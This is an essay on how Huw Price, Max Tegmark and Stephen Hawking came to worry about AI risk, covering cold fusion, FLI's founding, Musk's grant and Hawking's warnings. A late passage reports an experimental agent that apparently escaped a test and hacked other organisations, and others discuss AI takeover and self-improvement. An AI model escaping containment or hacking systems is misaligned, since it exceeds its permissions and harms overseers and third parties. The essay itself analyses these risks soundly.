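Price's own interest began with a joke on Facebook late in 2011, a few months after the taxi ride. A physicist friend had noticed two claims from Italy that seemed to break the laws of physics. A team at the Gran Sasso laboratory reported particles that travelled faster than light, and an engineer called Andrea Rossi said he had a working cold-fusion reactor. The friend found the faster-than-light particles more believable, because respectable scientists had measured them. Price bet the friend a dinner in favour of Rossi's claim, because everyone agrees that atomic nuclei hold huge amounts of energy and Rossi needed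 only an unknown way to release it.

The particle result turned out to come from a badly tightened optical cable, but Rossi's claims did not hold up either. In December 2015 Price wrote that fraud or a large measurement error seemed increasingly unlikely in Rossi's case. In March 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty, especially in Rossi's dealings with his American backer. The friend was therefore right to suspect a lone engineer with a chequered past, although he had been wrong about the particles.

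Price seems to treat good and bad reputations differently. In the taxi, Tallinn's good name had made him take a strange idea seriously, yet a few months later he argued that Rossi's bad name should not count for much. This is consistent if a good reputation is a reason to look at an idea and a bad one is no reason to refuse. But people have limited time, and an hour spent on one doubtful inventor can't be spent on another. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) pointed out that Price was a philosopher and not a physicist, and drew attention to who was paying, both of which a reader short of time might reasonably want to know.

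### The cost of being wrong

Price thought cold fusion would deserve serious attention even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of being real. He takes his main argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of being mistaken. Emergency rooms treat many patients with harmless chest pain as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than responding to a false alarm. Likewise, Price argues, a fruitless search for cold fusion would waste a little money, while ignoring a real source of clean energy could delay its use by decades.

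On these terms, a 5 per cent chance is more than Price needs. Google spent about $10 million on cold-fusion research from 2015. If a new source of clean energy were worth $1 trillion, a one in 100,000 chance of finding it would justify that spending. But the same calculation would justify giving $10 million to any inventor who promised something as valuable with no worse a chance of success. Funding a thousand such inventors would take $10 billion. Price admits that history has far more failed fringe ideas than vindicated ones, so funders can't decide which to support from the high stakes alone.

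Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They said they had not managed to create the conditions its supporters think necessary, and recommended more work. Their result counts against cold fusion, though not decisively.

Price went much further in 2022, when he judged claims by Clean Planet, a Japanese company that reported devices producing large amounts of unexplained heat, at least 80 per cent likely to be true. He reasoned that fraud was very unlikely and a gross error rather unlikely. But high stakes can only justify investigating a claim, not make it more probable, and his record with Rossi is a reason to discount his confidence. He admitted that the field had moved more slowly than he expected in 2015, when he compared it to a horse that was already bolting.

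He has not changed his mind since. The paper reappeared as a book chapter in 2024, and in January 2026 Messinger, Metzler and Price argued in *Gatekeeping* that cold fusion was a remarkable example of how not to police the borders of science. They describe a "modest renaissance" with government money in the United States and Europe, and they expect mainstream science to take notice eventually. They disclose that some of them work in the field, and they call their history "partial" in both senses of the word.

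Messinger and colleagues also show that not all scientists dismissed cold fusion immediately. In October 1989 Edward Teller, who in 1942 had raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere, spoke at a workshop on cold fusion in Washington. He called it a "low probability road into a thoroughly new area" and wanted the research to continue for the sake of pure science, but thought it far too early to talk about practical uses. Teller's position contains the most persuasive part of Price's argument without its optimism about particular devices.

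AI risk is a better example of Price's point than cold fusion. In 2012 he feared that it would sound flakey, but by 2023 many leading AI researchers were worried about it and the British government was holding a summit on it. Cold fusion has some new funding, but no experiment has yet persuaded most physicists. The history of AI risk shows that scientists can dismiss a subject for years and then have to catch up, though an idea is not more likely to be right because it was once disreputable.

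### "Big bang, low bar"

Price applied the same reasoning to AI after *Nature* published an editorial in 2023 that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present harms. He replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The title is his suggested slogan for this principle, which he wanted to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

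His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. The engineers were much closer, since two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

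Price proposes the accident rate of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, and estimates it at about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. The top of his earlier range for AI, 10 per cent, is a million times higher. The comparison is loose, because a flight lasts a few hours and his range covered a century, but a better match would not close a gap that size.

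Price considers the objection behind Bostrom's story of the unarmed mugger, that high enough stakes could justify almost any precaution. He answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that many of those people are leading experts. That is a good answer for AI, but it makes the slogan less important, because ordinary caution is enough if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 10 per cent. The slogan matters most when the chance is very small, and there Price has to rely on expert judgement to rule out threats like the mugger's.

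Price acknowledges that *Nature* had talked to academics who dismissed the existential risk, and some of the sceptics are major figures in AI. He argues that they still carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring a real danger could kill eight billion people. But he also says AI might bring enormous benefits, and in his cold-fusion papers he treats missing something good as a disaster too. People also die when a medical breakthrough comes ten years late. His principle is therefore a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't settle whether to slow AI down, and Price doesn't use it for that. He recommends that the same community work on both the immediate harms and the possible catastrophe, and he calls the quarrel between the two camps "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

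## Max Tegmark: a New Year's resolution and the founding of FLI

Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American cosmologist at MIT, helped organise the 2011 conference at which Price and Tallinn shared their taxi. Just over two years later he started his own institute. Tegmark (2017) tells the story in an epilogue to *Life 3.0* that he dates to a flight home from an FLI conference in January 2017.

Tegmark traces his concern to around 1981, when he learned about the nuclear arms race at fourteen. Since then, he writes, he has worried that technology is growing more powerful faster than people are gaining the wisdom to manage it. Rees's concern also began with nuclear weapons. Tegmark then skips about thirty years in his account, leaving out a paper on the end of the world that he wrote with Nick Bostrom.

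### The 2005 paper with Bostrom

Tegmark and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* in December 2005, the year Bostrom founded FHI. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gives the full argument. They wanted to know how often nature destroys planets like the Earth. They considered familiar causes, such as asteroids and exploding stars, and speculative ones, such as strangelets, small black holes and vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, a patch of empty space drops to a lower energy, and the change spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

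Tegmark and Bostrom thought that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gave a false sense of security, because it doesn't show that such disasters are very rare. Two hypothetical universes with a billion planets each illustrate why. Nothing ever destroys a planet in the first, while disasters have destroyed all but a thousand in the second. Observers in either universe will find that their own planet has survived, because nobody is left on the others, so they can't use its survival to work out which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to supervolcanoes. A huge eruption could happen tomorrow, but people can't expect to find traces of a past one that would have prevented them from existing.

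Our survival is still some evidence that such disasters are rare. But Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that it does not seem to rule out a universe in which disaster sterilises the average neighbourhood every 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of a planet lasting 4.6 billion years is one in a number with about 200,000 digits. Somebody would be that lucky only if the universe were vastly bigger than the part astronomers can see. If it isn't, the existence of anyone at all is strong evidence against so high a rate.

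To get round the problem, they looked for signs of disasters that they would have been able to see. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay would leave no such evidence, because it travels as fast as light, so nobody could see it coming.

For vacuum decay, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before destruction. When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form late planets, so nearly all observers should live on early ones. If τ were a billion years, a region would be about 60 times more likely to last five billion years than 9.1 billion, so observers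 on a planet that formed as late as the Earth would be unusual.

Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion. They rounded the second result to at most one such disaster per billion years, or about one chance in ten million per century.

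A safety report for the Brookhaven laboratory had suggested that natural collisions would cause these disasters at least a thousand times as often as a particle accelerator would. If so, the result also meant that the risk from accelerators was at most one in a trillion per year.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a mistake in the first version. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If disasters strike only existing planets, at a constant rate, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting until intelligent life appears, so the date of the Earth's formation can't be used to estimate the rate. Kent was right, and the argument works only for something like vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming. In the long version, dated 18 December, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes and used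 the formation date only to set a limit on the rate of vacuum decay.

Kent also pointed out that the thousandfold margin for accelerators shrinks to tenfold on the most cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year. He disputed that even one in a trillion was "reassuringly small". With six billion people alive, that risk amounts to an average of 0.006 deaths a year, but an accident would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom would have had trouble objecting to this reasoning, since he had argued in 2003 that even tiny reductions in existential risk are worth a long delay.

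The limits do not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or nanotechnology, because people have only just become able to cause such disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom remarked that "we still have plenty to worry about" and cited the books by Rees and John Leslie, as well as Bostrom's 2002 paper. So Tegmark knew the main writing on human extinction more than eight years before he founded FLI. He also knew some of the people. Rees commented on the paper, and in 2006 Tegmark published a physics paper with Rees, Anthony Aguirre and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. But the main result of the 2005 paper is reassuring, so the paper does not show that he was alarmed.

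### January and February 2014

Tegmark's first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, came out in January 2014. It is mostly about physics, but he decided to "sneak a chapter" into it about managing powerful technology. He must have finished that chapter before he made his New Year's resolution, which was to stop complaining about anything without also thinking seriously about what he could do about it.

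During the book tour that month, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discussed starting a nonprofit. She wanted a name as unlike "Doom & Gloom Institute" as possible. Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on the Future of Life Institute, which also sounded more inclusive. On 22 January they had dinner in Santa Cruz with Aguirre, an old friend, and persuaded him to join them.

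The tour reached London the following week. Tegmark was thinking a lot about AI, so he contacted Demis Hassabis, who had visited him at MIT two years earlier. Hassabis invited him to DeepMind, which Google had just bought for about $650 million. Tegmark was amazed at how much the company had grown, and seeing so many talented people trying to "solve intelligence" gave him "a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility".

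The next evening he called Jaan Tallinn on Skype and explained the plan. Within an hour Tallinn had agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year.

The next day, Tegmark went to the Science Museum. He saw an early steam locomotive, Charles Babbage's calculating machine, a replica of the Apollo 11 lander and an exhibit on how scientists came to understand the brain. He cried on his way out, in the crowded tunnel to South Kensington station. People had built machines to outperform their muscles and then their minds, and he wondered whether humanity was bound to make itself obsolete.

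Five days later the couple invited Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, to their home. She had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and founded a shared house for young idealists. Tegmark wanted her to lead FLI's volunteers, and he writes that FLI "had been born" before they finished their sushi. By his account, the meeting took place in the first week of February, about two weeks after the dinner with Aguirre.

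The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, when the five founders celebrated FLI's incorporation on the 23rd and held a public launch at MIT the next day. February is also a reasonable date, and a better one for working out what persuaded them.

More importantly, Tegmark has given two different dates for the resolution. He told Wiblin and Harris (2022), on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he made it on 1 January 2015 and that it led him to start FLI. But by then FLI had existed for months, and its first conference was due to open in Puerto Rico the next day. Only the 2014 date in his book fits, and he also wrote it down five years before the podcast.

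### What changed his mind and what made him act

The resolution led Tegmark to act on a danger he already believed in. It gave him no new evidence that nuclear weapons or AI were dangerous. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had caught himself spending a lot of time complaining that people weren't taking AI safety seriously.

Tegmark had already chosen FLI's name and recruited Aguirre when he visited DeepMind, so the visit does not explain why he founded the institute. It did make advanced AI feel more likely to him, and may have led FLI to concentrate on AI. The launch had speakers on synthetic biology, genetics, the economy, autonomous weapons and long-term AI (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). None had nuclear war as a subject, although that danger had worried Tegmark first.

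Tegmark remained interested in nuclear risk even after AI became his institute's main work. Tegmark (2015) examined how faster computers affect nuclear policy, both by improving simulations of nuclear winter and by changing the chance of an accidental war. He called humanity's record of dealing with such risks "inexcusably pathetic".

It is less clear who or what first made him worry about AI. Bostrom, Hassabis and Tallinn may each have influenced him, and Tallinn gave a talk about it at the 2011 conference that Tegmark helped to organise, but Tegmark doesn't credit any of them in the epilogue with changing his mind. When he explains his view, he usually starts from physics. He says that intelligence is information processing, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon does it. He told Wiblin that people are blobs of quarks and electrons, and obviously not the best possible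 blobs for thinking.

He adds that engineers don't have to understand the brain first. They built aeroplanes about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird. Like Price, he also says that evolution worked under limits that don't apply to machines. These arguments show that such machines are possible, but they don't explain why Tegmark started an institute in 2014 and not in 2004, when he could have made the same arguments.

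Tegmark probably kept his New Year's resolution because he had practical help. He had a partner who wanted to found the institute with him, a friend who knew how to run a nonprofit and another friend with money. It took him an hour to raise $100,000 a year in funding.

Tegmark's account of his feelings may be coloured by when and why he wrote it. He wrote it three years later, in high spirits after a conference that had gone better than he had hoped. He also ends the book by urging readers to become "mindful optimists", who expect good things if people plan and work for them, so a story that begins with tears and ends in hope suits his purpose. His dates are better supported, since news of Google's purchase of DeepMind broke on 26 January 2014, which fits a visit the week after the dinner in Santa Cruz.

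Tegmark says that a sense of inevitability upset him in London, and that his first three years at FLI, when he saw unpaid volunteers make a difference, cured him of it. So between 2014 and 2017 he mainly changed his mind about how much people could do about the danger.

Tegmark's choice of research is stronger evidence of his conviction. After 25 years in cosmology, he moved his MIT group to machine learning in about 2016. When the podcast host Rana el Kaliouby brought up the move in Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, Tegmark asked what the point of tenure was "if you're not going to use it".

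Tegmark's group works on what he calls intelligible intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, he says he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it was beneficial. His plan is to train a neural network to do something clever, then transfer what it has learned to a simpler system that people can check. In one project, his team's program took an hour to work out from data on the planets' motion that they move in ellipses, a discovery that took Johannes Kepler four years. But an ellipse has a short formula, and nobody knows whether what a large language model has learned can be written in a form that people could check.

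### FQXi's experience and Musk's $10 million

Tegmark and Aguirre had learned how to award grants by running physics competitions at the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi). Tegmark says this is the only reason FLI could open applications for AI safety grants a week after it announced Elon Musk's gift. About 300 teams applied for roughly $100 million in total, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37. FQXi had also brought Price and Tallinn together, so it contributed to both CSER and FLI, although it wasn't set up for that purpose.

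Tegmark contacted Musk after Musk tweeted about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014. They spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's advisory board, attend the conference in Puerto Rico and perhaps pay for a research programme.

On 27 December Tegmark reached Musk again on a bad line to Uruguay, and Musk said, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, letting reckless developers press ahead while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark replied that the programme would make the subject respectable and get more AI researchers to work on it. After the line went dead, Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years, and added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

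This was six days before the conference opened, so nothing said there can have persuaded Musk to make the offer. The preparations probably helped, because he mentioned in the email that he had looked at FLI's documents. On the night, he nearly postponed the announcement because SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and did not want the distraction. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want publicity either. Musk announced the gift to the room without giving the amount, and FLI published the details on 15 January.

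His objection was a good one, because safety research can reassure people more than it should. Tegmark answered by describing the research's benefits, but they don't remove that risk. Government agencies, however, were funding almost no such work at the time. Without the grants, reckless developers would probably have continued anyway, with fewer people studying what might go wrong.

### From "pitfalls" to prohibition

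In 2015 Tegmark was careful not to alarm anyone. He kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico conference, and "pitfalls" was the most frightening word in its open letter. He wanted AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on work they could start at once.

FLI held its next conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The attendees agreed on 23 principles, each with at least 90 per cent support. The principles mentioned existential risk and superintelligence, which Tegmark thought would have been impossible two years earlier. He had once seen AI researchers as people he needed to win over, but now felt that they were all "on the same team". He also counted the founding of OpenAI among the recent gains for AI safety.

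By 2022 Tegmark was much gloomier. He told Wiblin and Harris that AI was developing in what he considered the worst way. He had hoped that very capable systems would be hard to build, leaving more time for safety research, and that people would understand how the systems worked. Instead, companies had found that they could get surprisingly far by adding data and computing power to "humongous black boxes", a reason for worry that he could not have given in 2014.

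FLI called for a six-month pause in March 2023. *Summary*, an EA Forum post about a podcast Tegmark recorded a few hours earlier, lists his reasons for expecting machines with human-level general intelligence sooner than most safety researchers did. Training a model to predict the next word had produced unexpectedly broad abilities, and small design improvements were bringing large gains.

In June 2025, in an interview reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark said that people were "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than to controlling it. That October, FLI issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which he explained on the radio in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* describes the ban as lasting until there is broad scientific consensus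 and public support. Unlike FLI's earlier proposed pause, which would have ended after six months, the ban has no end date, and scientists might never agree that it is safe to lift it.

His view of self-improving AI changed in the same way. One of the Asilomar principles would allow systems that redesign themselves, under strict safety and control measures. In the summer of 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said there had to be a red line forbidding anyone to build them. He expects each generation of such systems to design the next, until people are to AI as mice or snails are to people.

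The interview followed OpenAI's admission that one of its experimental agents had escaped from a test and hacked into several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Tegmark called this "a canary in the coal mine" and said that AI systems now had goals of their own. But by his own description, the agent had spent four and a half days trying to complete a task OpenAI had set, so it had chosen only the method. The incident supports Bostrom's argument that a machine with a harmless goal may have reasons to break out and seize resources, but it is weaker evidence that machines are developing goals of their own.

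The computer scientist Oren Etzioni debated the incident with him that autumn. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether it was rogue AI or human error. It could easily be both, if people left a way out and the agent found it. They agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, so the dispute made little difference to what they recommended.

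Tegmark now often describes superintelligence as a new species. He explained why in an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He defines a species as something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, and says AI can already copy itself. People keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but kill ants that get in the way. If robots ran the world and wanted to cover California with data centres, they might treat people who defended their homes as an obstacle. In the museum in 2014, Tegmark feared that people would become obsolete. He now puts more weight on the possibility that they would permanently lose control.

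He is less precise about when this might happen. He told Democracy Now! that most AI company leaders expected machines to match a well-educated person within about two years, though some thought it would take five. He also cited a study he had co-written, which put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way there and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. OpenAI released those models in March 2023 and August 2025, so a straight line through the two scores would reach 100 per cent in early 2029. But progress may not follow a straight line, because the last few abilities may be much easier or harder to achieve than the rest.

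His methods have changed as much as his message. In 2015 he tried to build agreement among experts in private. FLI now grades AI companies publicly, and in the summer of 2026 it gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. It also runs campaigns such as "Protect What's Human". Tegmark says he wants the government to treat AI companies like restaurants and drug makers, which must meet safety standards before they can sell anything. He still sees some cause for optimism. In TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), he said that US policymaking had shifted more in three months than in the previous decade, which he called "amazing".

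The arms race that frightened him at fourteen has also become one of his reasons for hope. When people object that China would never agree to limits on AI, he replies that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter didn't trust each other either, but still made deals on nuclear weapons because neither wanted a nuclear war. Their main agreement, the SALT II treaty of 1979, is a mixed precedent, because the US Senate never ratified it, though both governments largely kept to its limits for several years. It also dealt with missile silos and bombers, which each side could count by satellite. Satellites can spot large data centres too, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

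## Stephen Hawking: a public voice with no published conversion story

Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist who worked out that black holes should slowly evaporate, was probably the most famous person to warn about AI in the 2010s. He founded none of the institutes, but he advised two. Vice reported on 8 January 2013 that he had joined the board of the Cambridge project that became CSER, and that September The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* listed him as an adviser. He was also a founding member of FLI's scientific advisory board, and in 2016 he gave a speech to open CFI.

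Hawking seems never to have said in public what persuaded him. In lectures and interviews he gave reasons to worry about AI, but didn't name a book, person or event that changed his mind. In the Future of Life Institute's tribute, *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, Tegmark praises him for "sounding the alarm" about nuclear weapons and AI but doesn't explain how he came to be alarmed. There may have been no sudden change, because by the mid-1990s he was already talking about machines replacing people.

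### Machines as the next form of life

In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) defined life broadly enough to include a computer virus, which contains instructions for copying itself and uses its host to carry them out. He thought it might reveal something about human nature that the only life people had created was "purely destructive".

He also treated books as part of evolution. He estimated that human DNA holds about 100 million bits of useful information, as much as 50 paperback romances. A large national library holds about 100,000 times as much. Genes change by roughly one bit a year, but people add far more than that to libraries. He expected this period of evolution through books to be short, because people would soon be able to redesign their own DNA or build machines that redesigned themselves. Such machines could travel to other stars, mine planets for material and make copies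 of themselves. They might eventually replace life based on DNA, as DNA may have replaced something earlier.

Hawking described all this calmly. In the same lecture, he listed nuclear war, a genetically engineered virus and a runaway greenhouse effect as dangers to humanity. He already thought that machines might replace people, but he did not include this in the list.

Two years later Hawking spoke at the White House, on 6 March according to Physics World's *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998). In *Science in the Next Millennium*, he told the Clintons that computers were then less complex than an earthworm's brain, but that their speed and complexity doubled every 18 months. He expected this to continue until they were about as complex as a human brain. He argued that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers intelligent,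 and that intelligent computers could design better ones. This is essentially I. J. Good's argument, though Hawking did not mention Good. Hawking added that "not much" of it would happen in the next hundred years.

By September 2001 Hawking sounded much more urgent. The German magazine *Focus* had asked him whether robots or genetically improved humans were more likely to succeed mankind. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, reported that he wanted people to undergo genetic engineering so that computers would not overtake them. Ray Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words, which were published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). He had written, "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." He thought genetic engineering would be slow, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change. He urgently wanted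 a direct connection between computers and the brain.

A computer that doubles its speed every 18 months becomes about 4,000 times faster in 18 years, but not necessarily 4,000 times more intelligent. Hawking himself had said in 1998 that computers were fast but showed "no sign of intelligence". The newspapers were partly right about him, though. Carrell quotes him as saying that people should pursue genetic engineering if they want biological systems to stay ahead of electronic ones. That sentence isn't in the wording he gave Kurzweil's website, but he had said something very similar at the White House. He probably favoured both remedies and thought one would take much longer.

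It is unclear why his timetable shortened so much in three years. Bill Joy's warning in *Wired* came out in 2000, but Hawking did not refer to it in his answer. Bostrom's paper on existential risks can't have been the reason, since it appeared six months after the interview. Tegmark's influence is harder to rule out. The photograph in his tribute has the file name "max_hawking_010830", which looks like the date 30 August 2001, four days before the interview came out. The two cosmologists may have known each other by then, but the argument about computers designing better computers was already in the 1998 lecture.

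### The article about *Transcendence*

In April 2014 Hawking signed an article with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Nobel-winning MIT physicist Frank Wilczek, and Tegmark. The occasion was the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind ends up in a supercomputer. The Huffington Post published the article on 19 April, and The Independent published a British version on 1 May under the title *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

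The four men warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri, and predicted that the coming decades would make these look minor. They argued that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so more intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but warned that it might also be the last.

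They wrote that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might later bring both great wealth and great economic disruption. They saw no fundamental limit to what AI could achieve in the longer term, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They cited Good's idea that machines could then keep improving their own design. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

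The four men asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply that the aliens should call when they got here and that somebody would leave the lights on, but the four men thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. They said that little serious research was under way outside four non-profit institutes: CSER, FHI, FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

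The comparison works well against people who expect superintelligence within decades but see no need to prepare. It does little to persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because in the story the aliens have announced their arrival. Like Price's comparison with gorillas, it also leaves out that people can try to choose the machines' goals, or decide not to build them. Russell makes this point himself in *Human Compatible* and treats it as a further reason to start work. He also thinks superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive than aliens.

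The article gives no probability and no date. CSER went further when it announced the article, calling the risks "very plausible".

Readers of the British version also would not have learned that the signatories had ties to some of the institutes they recommended. Moss (2014) described Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board that May, and Tegmark had just founded FLI. The biographical notes listed their university posts, prizes and books but not these ties. The omission doesn't weaken the argument, but readers might have wanted to know about the ties.

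### Who wrote it

It isn't clear who wrote the first draft. Tegmark has called the article FLI's first project, which suggests that he organised it, but at least two of its best-known passages came from Russell, who had used them in a November 2013 talk to a mostly retired audience at Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. Russell offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including universal death, eternal life and a visit from superior aliens, and chose superintelligent AI. He also asked the audience to imagine getting 30 to 50 years' notice of the aliens' arrival, and in a later version of the talk he had humanity answer their email with an out-of-office reply.

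The sentence about particles sounds more like Tegmark, with his talk of blobs of quarks, than Hawking. The article doesn't mention Hawking's favourite points, which were the 18-month doubling of computer power, the slowness of biological evolution and the need to connect computers to the brain, although he returned to two of these in interviews that December. Hawking may have edited the text or suggested parts of it, but its wording is poor evidence of how he reached his view.

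Wilczek's part is even harder to trace, and he does not appear to have explained why he signed. Moss described the other three as CSER advisers, but not him. Tegmark probably brought him in, since both worked at MIT and they had published a physics paper together in 2006. According to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article, Wilczek also joined FLI's scientific advisory board, with Russell and Hawking.

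*The Independent* named only Hawking in its headline and called the authors "a group of leading scientists" underneath. As a result, a line that Russell had tried out on a small gallery audience reached many readers as Hawking's opinion. Hawking used it again when he opened CFI.

### From the BBC to the last book

Hawking gave his most quoted warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about the new software that helped him speak. The software learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. He said simple AI had been very useful, but "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he explained that such an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back.

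That week he gave another newspaper, the Financial Times, almost the same answer he had given *Focus* in 2001, including the figures of 18 years for genetic engineering and 18 months for computers. *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* also reports his view that a disaster to the Earth is a "near certainty" in the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. If "near certainty" means 95 per cent, the risk is between 3 and 26 per cent per century, well below Martin Rees's even odds of a major setback by 2100. Hawking's remedy was to colonise space, so that a disaster on Earth would not end the human race. Colonies might well save people from an asteroid, but would help much less against a machine that could follow them.

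The dates and wording of Hawking's warnings count against two magazine accounts of where they came from. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom said Hawking had "echoed" the warning in *Superintelligence*, but Hawking had given his own version 13 years before the book came out. Scientific American quoted his remark to the BBC and wrote that Hawking, Musk and Gates were all responding to Tegmark's initiative, but Hawking was answering a question about his software. Tegmark gave him new occasions to speak about AI, though Hawking's worry predated FLI.

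The repetition is weaker evidence that his thinking had not changed. Writing was very slow for Hawking, so he had a practical reason to reuse old answers even if he had new ideas. His argument did change over the next year. In January 2015 he signed FLI's open letter on AI, and in July Fortune (2015) announced that he would take questions about AI on Reddit. His answers came out in October, when Tegmark (2015) posted them for FLI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

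When a teacher of AI told Hawking that the real danger was complicated code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases, he replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent machine would be very good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if its goals differed from theirs. He compared this to someone building a dam, who floods an ants' nest without hating ants. Quartz's *Robots aren’t just taking our jobs, they’re making society more unequal* also quotes his suggestion that machines might one day exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. In another answer he made the same point as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and credited it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

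In 2001 Hawking worried that computers would surpass people, and he wanted to improve human abilities so that people could keep up. By 2015 he worried about the goals machines would pursue, and he wanted researchers to work on those goals. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark, who all wrote about machines' goals and had advised CSER alongside him, probably changed his argument more than his level of concern.

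Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, was less careful about this, telling the audience at CFI's opening that AI "could develop a will of its own". That sounds more like the malice he had played down a year earlier, though he may have meant only that AI's goals might conflict with human ones. He recalled that he "and a few others" had called for research in 2014, and joked that he was glad someone had listened. Margaret Boden, who spoke at the same event, saw almost the opposite danger. She warned in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* that AI's limitations could do grave harm if people used it uncritically.

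Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. His family and colleagues completed it using his archive, so the book is of little use for dating his opinions. The earthworm reappears in the chapter on AI, where Hawking argues that its brain works much like a computer, and that evolution implies no difference in kind between an earthworm's brain and a person's. He concludes that a computer could match or exceed human intelligence. The claim about evolution is doubtful, since many small changes can add up to a difference in kind, as when cooling water turns to ice. But Price's simpler point that the brain is a physical object would have been enough without it.

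### Whether a physicist's opinion should count

Russell was the only one of the four signatories who worked on AI. In an online discussion of the article that April, one reader gave little weight to the physicists, who were well outside their field, but was startled to see Russell's name. Another regretted that Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, had not signed, though it is unclear whether anyone had asked him.

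The objection is stronger against some of Hawking's claims than others. A physicist can speak with some authority about whether the laws of nature allow a machine to think better than a brain, so the sentence about particles is probably the safest in the article. Physics is much less help in predicting when such a machine will arrive or whether anyone could control it. Hawking's 1998 prediction that little would happen for a hundred years now looks wrong.

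He was not a reliable forecaster in his own field either. In 1980 he gave even odds that physicists would find a complete theory of the basic laws of nature within twenty years. He later gave the same odds at the White House for the next twenty years, and that deadline passed about a week before he died. These two misses are a reason not to treat his guesses about other people's fields as expert predictions, though both forecasts would fail a quarter of the time even if his odds were right.

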